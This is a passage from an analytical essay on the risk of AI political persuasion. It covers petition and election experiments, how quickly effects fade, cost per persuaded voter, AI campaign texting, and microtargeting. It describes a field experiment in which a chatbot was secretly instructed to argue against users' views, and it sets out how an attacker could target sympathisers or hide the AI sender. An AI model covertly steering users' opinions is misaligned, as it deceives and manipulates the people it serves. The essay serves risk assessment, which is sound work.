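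The first experiment compared 15 versions of the chatbot, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In the second, all eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so there was little variation to explain. Because the result compares versions of the chatbot, it doesn't rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

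Giving people facts changed their opinions without a matching effect on signatures, a pattern that is harder to explain away. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but had no effect on signatures. In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

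Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already agreed with it. The first pattern matches the election experiments of Lin and colleagues, where chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. The petition comparison was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main result, but the rise in signing among supporters makes sense, because many people support causes they have never acted on, and some of them need only a small prompt to act.

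Suppose 1,000 people agree with a petition and 300 of them would sign it if asked. If a chatbot talks to all of them and 500 sign, it has produced 200 more signatures without changing anyone's opinion, so a poll taken before and after would show no change. The harm equation counts only acts. An attacker who wants more people at a violent protest, or more money for an extremist group, can start with those who already sympathise and skip the hardest part of persuasion. An evaluation that measures only attitudes would underestimate such an attacker's chances.

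The petition results support only some versions of this threat. Signing is free and takes a minute, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that more demanding behaviour needs separate study. The effect on signing was strongest among sympathisers, so the experiments are also only weak evidence that AI could get people to act against their own preference, as it would have to do to stop a candidate's supporters from voting.

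### How quickly the effect fades

Opinions drift back after the conversation ends. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai found that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after the same period. Changes in feeling may fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans see environmental policy, but most of the gain had gone within a week.

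In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects again five to ten months after the contest with expert persuaders. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous with a new £1 bonus some months later than people who had not.

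The decline seems to slow. If an effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained after five to ten months. Perhaps a few people change their minds for good while most return to their earlier views, but we can't tell from the averages.

How much the fading of persuasion protects people depends on when the harmful act takes place. A voter persuaded in September may have largely returned to their earlier view by November, so an attacker would have to wait until the last days of the campaign or keep talking to the same people. Fading doesn't protect someone persuaded to sign a document or make a payment, because they do so before the effect wears off.

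### Paid attention

Nearly all these figures come from studies that paid people to take part. Participants in the petition and expert experiments earned about £12 an hour and opened the chat because it was part of a 15-minute task. Outside such studies, most people delete unexpected political messages.

In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. Some of the change in their views was still there months later, so they weren't simply telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. But the experiments remove most of what competes with a message in ordinary life, including opposing arguments and the option of doing something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation in a paid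 survey moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, far more than two months of covert persuasion did.

People who start a political chat with an AI unprompted might move more or less than paid participants. They probably have firmer opinions, which would make them harder to convert, but they may also be more sympathetic to the cause and so easier to mobilise.

The figures measure effects only among people who had a conversation. If one in 100 people contacted had a full conversation, and those people responded as the petition signers did, an effect of 19.7 points would average about 0.2 points across everyone contacted.

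## How many people can be brought into contact with the message

In a 1992 book, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first receives a message, then accepts or rejects it. Researchers who run survey experiments pay people to receive the message, but an attacker may have to send a hundred texts to start one conversation.

In the harm equation, doubling the share of people exposed adds as much harm as doubling the change in probability, but one may be much easier to double than the other. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. A widely shared post can reach a hundred times as many people as an ordinary one, but hardly any message is a hundred times as persuasive as the average.

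In the contest with expert persuaders, even the AI was less than three times as effective as ordinary people. Suppose one video reaches 10 million viewers and persuades one in 2,000, while another is three times as persuasive but reaches only 100,000. The first persuades 5,000 people and the second 150.

The argument works best when comparing messages of the same kind. A headline and a ten-minute conversation can differ enormously in persuasiveness, but the conversation is much harder to deliver. An attacker therefore can't maximize persuasiveness and reach separately, and may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

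### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Chatbots seem to offer a way round this, because so many people already talk to them. A company, or anyone who gained control of its chatbot's instructions, could quietly instruct the chatbot to favour one side. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran a field experiment on this threat model in the summer of 2026 and reported it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

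The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, file uploads and voice. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

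One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against whatever view the person already held on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone). The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally, such as in a chat about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same service without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

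The researchers tried to make the covert chatbot's task easy. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work. Participants also earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

Even so, the message reached people slowly. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Exposure nearly doubled, to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

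The covert chatbot moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the corresponding changes in support were one and 21 percentage points, though the one-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

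The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect among those reached, the researchers divided it by 0.51. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised by that amount the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side, a stricter test than a mere mention. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

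Low exposure therefore explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five has to do with the contact itself, which was much weaker than a conversation about basic income. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

The covert remarks probably also had less effect because their influence had time to fade. The open conversation took place just before the final questions, while the covert remarks could be weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert remark in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and warn against treating it as causal, but it fits the decay found in other experiments.

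Delivering more passing remarks might not change people's views much more. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for people with few openings, but their views changed no more. Both numbers are small, so the comparison is weak evidence of what twenty such conversations would do.

A test on the same platform before the main experiment shows the value of guaranteed exposure. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so the subject was certain to come up. For a randomly chosen group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to favour social media. Those participants became 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than people who got a balanced chatbot, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about five times the effect of the eight-week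 campaign.

Some people in the covert group noticed something wrong with the service. On average, the group rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also 0.113 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent a similar number of messages, although the weekly payment gave them a reason to keep using it.

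A company with paying customers would care about that loss of goodwill, which would probably grow if its chatbot argued more forcefully. The open conversation raised ratings of "trying to persuade" about twelve times as much as the covert chatbot did. Someone who hijacked a chatbot for the last month of a campaign would have less reason to care about keeping its users.

Velez and colleagues add that "effects of this size could matter in a close election". Suppose a million voters in a state use a chatbot whose owner favours one candidate, and half of them prefer the opponent. A shift of one point among those 500,000 people would win over 5,000. But the one-point estimate is uncertain, and it comes from an issue on which people should be easy to persuade. The researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

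A determined company might also do better than the researchers did, because they deliberately used a restrained instruction and didn't train the models to persuade. A company that went further would run a greater risk of getting caught, since covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, where outside auditors can look for it.

### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

A chatbot has its best opportunity to deliver a political message when the user raises politics first. Velez and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over five weeks before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. A wider category covering politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations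 were about the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

These are shares of conversations, and the share of people reached can be much larger. In the covert experiment, 3.4% of conversations were enough to reach 60% of people over eight weeks. At a rate of 0.51%, someone who has 200 chats before an election would discuss it about once on average. But people who follow politics closely probably account for most of these conversations, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

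Some of the conversations are long. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia graphic designer, Adam Johnson, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT declined to tell him how to vote, but a chatbot with other instructions would have had his attention for the whole evening. Several other voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage, where a biased chatbot would probably have more influence.

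### What it costs to persuade one voter

An attacker who doesn't control a popular chatbot has to pay for people's attention. In their 2025 framework for assessing persuasion risks, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on treating the two methods differently.

The calculation starts from a survey experiment on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Talking to a chatbot and watching a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about five points higher a month later. The calculation uses the five-point figure, so a "persuaded voter" is someone who supports the policy a month later because of the message. That person may still vote as before.

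For advertising, Chen and his co-authors asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would survive in real life, where nobody instructs viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, which cuts the effect from five points to 0.05. An unskippable YouTube advert costs about five cents per showing, according to practitioners with experience of the 2024 campaign. At an effect of 0.05 points, persuading one person takes 2,000 showings, which cost $100.

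They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, counting any in which the person wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents for computing. They assumed that each conversation would have its full five-point effect, so persuading one person would take 20 conversations and cost $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced this to $53. Recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, reduced it to $48.

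The calculation thus removes 99% of the advertising effect and none of the chatbot effect. If both methods keep the same share of their survey effect, the costs per persuaded voter are very different:

| Method | Cost per contact | As published | Both keep 14% | Both keep 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |
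| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |

Persuading someone through the unpaid Meta chatbot costs about 74 times as much as through advertising, whatever discount is applied equally to both. The two had equal effects in the survey, so the difference comes entirely from the price per contact.

Applying the same discount for inattention to adverts and chatbot conversations probably underestimates the chatbot's reach. People who click on an invitation and type a message have chosen to take part, whereas viewers of an unskippable advert may be looking elsewhere. The price per conversation already covers the people who ignored the invitation, so a discount for inattention would partly count them twice.

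However, assuming the full effect is too generous, because the typical participant in the survey experiment wrote four messages, while the Meta count includes people who wrote one and left. Chen and colleagues also compared transcripts and found signs that Prolific participants were easier to persuade or more willing to engage than Meta users. The covert experiment doesn't show how much to lower the estimate, because it tested passing remarks rather than conversations people had agreed to have.

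The comparison doesn't depend much on how much of its survey effect the chatbot loses. If advertising keeps 14% of its survey effect, it costs $7 per persuaded voter, while a chatbot costs at least $48 even if it keeps its full effect. The cheapest chatbot option costs less per persuaded voter than advertising only if advertising keeps less than about 2% of its survey effect. For the unpaid Meta version, the limit is about 1.4%.

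Chen and his co-authors chose 1% because field studies often find minimal effects from real campaigns and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive a message will be. These are good reasons to doubt the 14%, but they also cast doubt on whether a chatbot would do as well outside a survey as inside one.

Better models narrow the gap but don't close it. In the 2026 comparison of frontier models by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the same tuition question. If that lead lasted a month, the cost for unpaid Meta users would fall from $74 to $49 at full effect, or from $526 to $350 if the effect is discounted to 14%.

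The framework has since been published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the published version puts the cost at $48 to $75 for chatbots and still $100 for traditional methods. The number of participants in the first experiment changed from 5,198 to 5,150. Since the costs barely changed, the published version probably uses the same uneven discounts.

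Both versions conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a conversation with all of them would persuade 5,500 people at full effect. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of $1 and 73 of them, fewer than one in 100, wrote at least two messages. Showing the offer to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people at full effect, or 8,000 at 14% of that effect. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000 of them at a pessimistic 1% of the full effect, or 294,000 at 14%.

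These prices apply to an attacker who has to buy each conversation. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, but loses goodwill by using the chatbot to spread the message.

### AI texting in the 2026 campaigns

In 2026, American campaigns also started conversations by texting people. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, sends mass texts in the hope that recipients will reply to a chatbot. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos trains the chatbot on material such as the candidate's website and past remarks, and that voters can text it at any time during the campaign. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that Convos helped ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, with about half that many signed up by July.

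In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that April, a group called Defend Our Courts tried to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, by using a Convos assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio quotes one message that offered to answer questions about Taylor's record "any time before you head to the polls". Taylor won, but that doesn't show whether the assistant changed any votes.

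CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns were experimenting with AI texting by the end of October. They included the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

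The best figures on reach come from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in the business. He told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people contacted have a long conversation. These numbers come from someone selling the product, and some of the replies are presumably requests to stop.

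If a text costs four cents (an assumed price), a conversation costs about $4 at Santalucia's rate, close to what Chen and his co-authors paid on Meta. If 25,000 conversations had the five-point effect from their survey, they would persuade 1,250 people, spread across all the company's campaigns. That could matter in a very close local race. This estimate is generous, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate.

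Campaigns may still benefit from texting supporters, because in the petition experiments a chatbot could get people to act on views they already held. Asking sympathisers to vote or volunteer might therefore gain a campaign more than arguing with opponents. The companies' figures don't show whether the conversations persuaded anyone or got supporters to act.

Campaigns also have to consider how people feel about getting such messages. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaigner was a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

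People judged the AI version more harshly on five of the six measures. On seven-point scales, they rated it 0.58 points less acceptable in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. They were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, and saw it as less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom.

The exception was willingness to take part, which AI did not measurably change in either country. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably than others to the chatbot compared with a human. Admitting an intention to persuade reduced willingness slightly in Britain, and the drop in the United States was too small to distinguish from zero.

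People disapprove of AI outreach but don't say they would refuse it. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to an imagined invitation, and what people say about a hypothetical conversation poorly predicts whether they will answer an unexpected text. Their dislike may show up later, when people tired of the messages block the campaign's number.

This penalty depends on people knowing that they are dealing with an AI. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose the AI in the first message, and Convos encourages its clients to do the same, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Disclosure may do little to make a message less persuasive. In the tuition experiment, a chatbot that called itself human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI, either immediately or five weeks later. A campaign that discloses its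 AI may therefore lose some goodwill but little persuasive power. An operator who hides both the AI and the sender avoids losing goodwill unless someone exposes the operation.

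## What targeting adds to the effect

Anyone who pays for each conversation will want it to have a larger effect. The usual suggestion is microtargeting, which uses data about individuals to decide who gets which message. It became notorious after the 2016 US presidential election, for which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data on 50 million voters. The firm's chief executive claimed that it had swayed people through their psychological weak points. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) says those claims were most likely exaggerated.

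Targeting covers both tailoring and selection, which *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) distinguishes. A fraudster tailors by writing one fake charity appeal for churchgoers and another for students, and selects by sending a single appeal only to people who gave money last year. Choosing the most suitable of several ready-made adverts for each person also counts as tailoring, because everybody still gets an advert.

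An attacker can tailor a message to try to move a given person further, or can take people's responses as they are and select those who respond more or whose response is worth more to the attacker.

### Matching adverts to people

The best-known evidence for tailoring is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). It reports three field experiments in which more than 3.5 million people saw adverts designed for different levels of extraversion or of openness to experience (a taste for the new and unfamiliar). Software can predict such traits from people's Facebook likes. Adverts that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

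Purchases are real behaviour, so they are stronger evidence than opinions in a survey. But 50% is the largest relative difference, and few people who see an online advert buy anything, so the rise in percentage points was probably tiny. It would still matter to a shop or a fraudster, whose income also rises by half, but it is weak evidence about whether targeting changes political opinions.

*Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* points out that the experiments concentrated on two traits and that their success depended heavily on the quality of the personality predictions. Another doubt is that advertising platforms commonly steer each advert towards the users most likely to respond to it. If that happened here, some of the apparent gain from tailoring came from the platform's selection of users.

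Simchon and his colleagues tested the idea on political adverts in four studies. British participants rated ten adverts for persuasiveness on a five-point scale and answered a questionnaire about openness. Two studies used real Facebook adverts, and the other two used adverts that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness. For each standard deviation of mismatch between person and advert, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 with the real adverts, by 0.03 with ChatGPT's, and by 0.01 with GPT-3's, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

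Simchon et al. then simulated 100,000 people and estimated that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would "persuade" another 2,490 of them. Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, notes that a few thousand votes in swing states can decide a presidential election. But the 2,490 are people whose rating of an advert would rise past the midpoint of the scale, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed. Simchon et al. defend the ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes or intentions, but that correlation is far too weak to estimate votes from ratings.

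A campaign deciding whether to pay for tailoring needs to know how much tailoring adds to the best single message it could send everyone. Ben Tappin, David Rand and three colleagues tested this in 2022, in survey experiments described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They used many video adverts about an immigration bill or universal basic income. More than 23,000 people either watched one of the adverts or got only basic information. A machine learning model used the results to predict which advert would work best on whom. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advert predicted to work best on them, the advert that had done best overall, or one picked at random, while a control group saw none.

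The adverts the model chose were up to 70% more persuasive than the best single advert. If that advert moved opinion by two points (an invented figure), the tailored ones would move it by 3.4. Targeting by one trait, such as party affiliation, worked as well as targeting by up to four. The gain depended on the issue. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, random and optimised adverts both shifted opinion on basic income, but only the targeted ones clearly shifted it on immigration.

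Many campaigns already look for their best single message. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. An attacker without such data may do better to start by looking for the best single message than by tailoring. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaigners are bad at judging how an advert will affect people unlike themselves, and so probably waste persuasive power when they choose which adverts to run.

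### Tailoring by AI

A language model can write a separate message for every recipient at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether that makes the messages more persuasive. Participants gave details such as their age, education and party, and GPT-4 wrote each of them a message on one of four political issues. Some got a message tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, some a message tailored to traits they did not have, and some a generic message. A control group allowed the researchers to estimate how far each kind moved opinion, in percentage points:

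| Issue | Tailored correctly | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message did at least as well as the correctly tailored one, and on China and NATO it did clearly better. Each extra trait added 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

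Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments may concern the issue itself and appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or its training may have pushed it towards the most common view in each group, so that its messages were stereotyped and put people off.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar result in two experiments, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on what teachers may say in class. GPT-4's messages and conversations moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did not clearly beat generic ones. The experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference but could easily have missed a one-point gain, which would be a quarter or more of the total effect. The researchers also had a newer model summarise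 the core argument of each message. The summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped strongly, so GPT-4 had apparently tailored mainly how it presented the same argument.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected later models to tailor better. Newer evidence gives that expectation only modest support. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, personal information never added more than a point to a chatbot's effect. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a test on climate policy, where tailoring should help because different groups want different policies. Highly specific messages were not uniquely powerful there either.

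In one of the two donation studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), where the human writers addressed their own demographic group, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones. They did not in the other study, where the writers had to address several groups. If this difference explains the results, effective tailoring depends on knowing the audience well, which a better model could still learn to do.

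### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared the tailored message with. On NATO, correctly tailored messages were almost six times as persuasive as incorrectly tailored ones, but a third less persuasive than the generic message. Bad tailoring can make a message less persuasive, so comparing good tailoring with bad exaggerates what an attacker would gain by replacing a decent generic message with a tailored one. Both donation studies had the same pattern, with falsely personalised appeals doing worst. Simchon and his co-authors measured only degrees of match, so their results can't show whether a matched advert beats a good generic one.

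Some comparisons also mix the effect of tailoring with other differences between AI and human persuaders. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. Part of that lead may not come from the information, since AI has outperformed human persuaders without it.

Whether targeting appears to work also depends on which outcome is measured. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, people who got a correctly tailored message were 4.3 points more likely than those who got the generic one to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. They noticed the fit, but the tailored message persuaded them no more than the generic one did. A study that had asked only for ratings might have concluded that targeting worked. *Sensed but Not Told* describes related experiments in which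 changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered people's trust and empathy without consistently altering what they gave to charity.

Researchers also disagree about which traits to use. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that a message tailored to simple demographics was never likely to work. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) explains their view that people who don't care much about their age or education won't care that a message reflects it, so a persuader should use personality or moral values instead. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, an AI-written iPhone advert for extraverts raised the price people said they would pay by $33 for each standard deviation of extraversion.

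In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information. A political campaign rarely knows a voter's personality, but a company whose chatbot has talked to the voter for a year might. The covert persuasion experiment on basic income came closer to that situation, because participants who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. The covert campaign still had little effect, partly because exposure was low, and the experiment did not separately test the value of the personal information.

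Hölbling and colleagues note that most studies of AI persuasion still use generic messages, so it is still fairly unclear how much tailoring with rich psychological data adds. For the data that campaigns usually hold, someone building a threat model might reasonably assume that tailoring multiplies the effect on opinion by between 1 and 1.7. The upper figure comes from Tappin's experiment and requires the attacker to have tested many adverts on thousands of people.

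### Choosing people who respond

Selection can produce a much larger multiplier, at least in principle. Suppose a message raises the chance of some act by ten percentage points in 5% of people and has no effect on the rest. Among people chosen at random, the average effect is 0.5 points. On a list where half the people are responders, it is five points:

**average effect on the list = share of responders on the list × effect on each responder**

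The tenfold gain comes entirely from leaving out people who would have ignored the message. The message and each person's reaction to it stay the same.

In a population of a million, this message would produce 5,000 extra acts if everybody received it. Sending it to a list of 100,000 that included all 50,000 responders would also produce 5,000. Selection saves the attacker 900,000 contacts but adds no acts. At $4 per conversation, roughly what chatbot conversations cost on Meta's platforms, the total cost falls from $4 million to $400,000. If a message costs almost nothing to send, the saving hardly matters, although a shorter list also means fewer people who might report the sender.

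Targeting increases the effect only if people differ in how they respond and the attacker can predict those differences. If the message moved everyone by 0.5 points, the population average would be the same as before, but the average for any list of targets would also be 0.5. If only 5% respond and the attacker can't tell who they are, the attacker's list will contain about 5% responders and will do no better than a random one. A somewhat useful prediction that raised the share to 10% would double the effect.

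Predicting responses is difficult because nobody can observe the same person with and without the message. A voter who backs the candidate after reading it may have planned to do so anyway. The attacker has to run experiments, compare groups with different traits, and hope that the patterns hold for new people. Rand told MIT News that a company selling goods can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while political campaigns struggle to get reliable information about attitudes and votes. A fraudster gets feedback similar to the company's, because he can see who pays.

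Some differences do seem predictable. *The persuasiveness of political targeting* (Chu, 2025) tracked the Facebook adverts that people saw before the 2021 Dutch election and found a stronger link between adverts and votes among people who knew less about politics. In the basic income experiment, a single open conversation moved people who had supported the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22, though the researchers made that comparison after the fact. If the difference holds up, an attacker who could identify the supporters would get an effect only about a sixth larger than the 0.36 for everyone together, far less than ten times the effect.

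Real campaigns may gain even less from targeting. Chu found that Dutch voters did not necessarily receive adverts that matched their party or the issues they cared about, and concluded that targeting under the EU's fairly strict data rules was less sophisticated than theory suggests.

### When people respond alike

The strongest evidence against large gains from selection in politics comes from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). Between March and November 2016, they ran 59 experiments on 49 presidential campaign adverts, with 34,000 Americans in all. In each experiment, some participants watched one or two campaign adverts and others watched a car insurance advert. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

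The average advert moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Coppock and his co-authors found little evidence that these small averages concealed large effects in particular groups, perhaps in opposite directions, as political scientists had often suspected. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside battleground states. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones. The main exception was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic adverts than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern.

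The experiments leave some room for targeting to increase an advert's effect. Choosing independents over Republicans would add nothing if an advert moved every group by the average of 0.7 points, but the researchers estimated that effects on vote choice varied with a standard deviation of two points. The most responsive combinations of advert and audience might therefore have shown effects of four or five points. The researchers call this variation small, which is fair if the concern is mass conversion, but an attacker who could find those combinations in advance would have about six times the average effect.

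It is also possible that the effects on votes didn't vary at all. The researchers tested whether the differences between groups were larger than chance would produce and reported a p-value of 0.96 for vote choice, which would mean an almost perfect fit with uniform effects. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects this to 0.0961. Differences that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if every group responded alike. The correction doesn't overturn the paper's conclusion, but the test now supports uniformity much less strongly.

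The comparison of groups was also imprecise. Independents moved 0.9 points more than Republicans on vote choice, with a margin of error of about four points either way. A group average can also hide differences inside the group. If the 5% who responded in the earlier example were spread evenly across parties and states, every group would show the same average effect of 0.5 points. Coppock and his co-authors did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, so an attacker with that information might find responders they could not.

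Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment, run six days before the 2020 election, suggests that it may be worth identifying unaligned voters and choosing adverts for them. The first 1,500 participants each saw one of five anti-Biden adverts at random, and a model trained on their answers then chose an advert for each of the next 900. Among unaligned people who had not yet voted, the model's choices reduced the share intending to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points compared with random adverts. The model's choices had no clear effect on partisans or on the sample as a whole.

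That estimate is large, but it comes from only 586 people. It is one of nine estimates covering three groups and three outcomes, and it lost statistical significance under a different type of regression. The comparison was also with random adverts, which are easier to beat than the best advert. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more unaligned voters, but it is too weak to base a forecast on.

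### Choosing people whose action counts for more

Even if everyone is equally persuadable, an attacker can gain by choosing people whose actions would do more damage. The finance clerks in the invoice scam were useful targets mainly because each could approve a large transfer. In the harm equation, choosing persuadable people raises the change in probability, while choosing people like the clerks raises the harm per act.

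In elections, targeting usually means choosing voters in a close state. Coppock and his co-authors found that adverts moved candidates' ratings almost equally in battleground states and elsewhere. The estimated effect on vote choice was 1.7 points lower in battleground states, with a margin of error of about two points, so adverts may work less well there. Even a weaker effect could be worth more to the attacker, because the same number of votes elsewhere would not change the result.

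Jacobs-Harukawa uses Arizona as an example. Biden won the state in 2020 by 0.3 percentage points, and 35.1% of its voters were registered as unaligned. A fall of 7.1 points in that group would reduce a candidate's share of the total vote by about 2.5 points, so roughly an eighth of the measured effect would have been enough to change the winner. But the calculation assumes that every unaligned voter sees the right advert and that its effect lasts until they vote.

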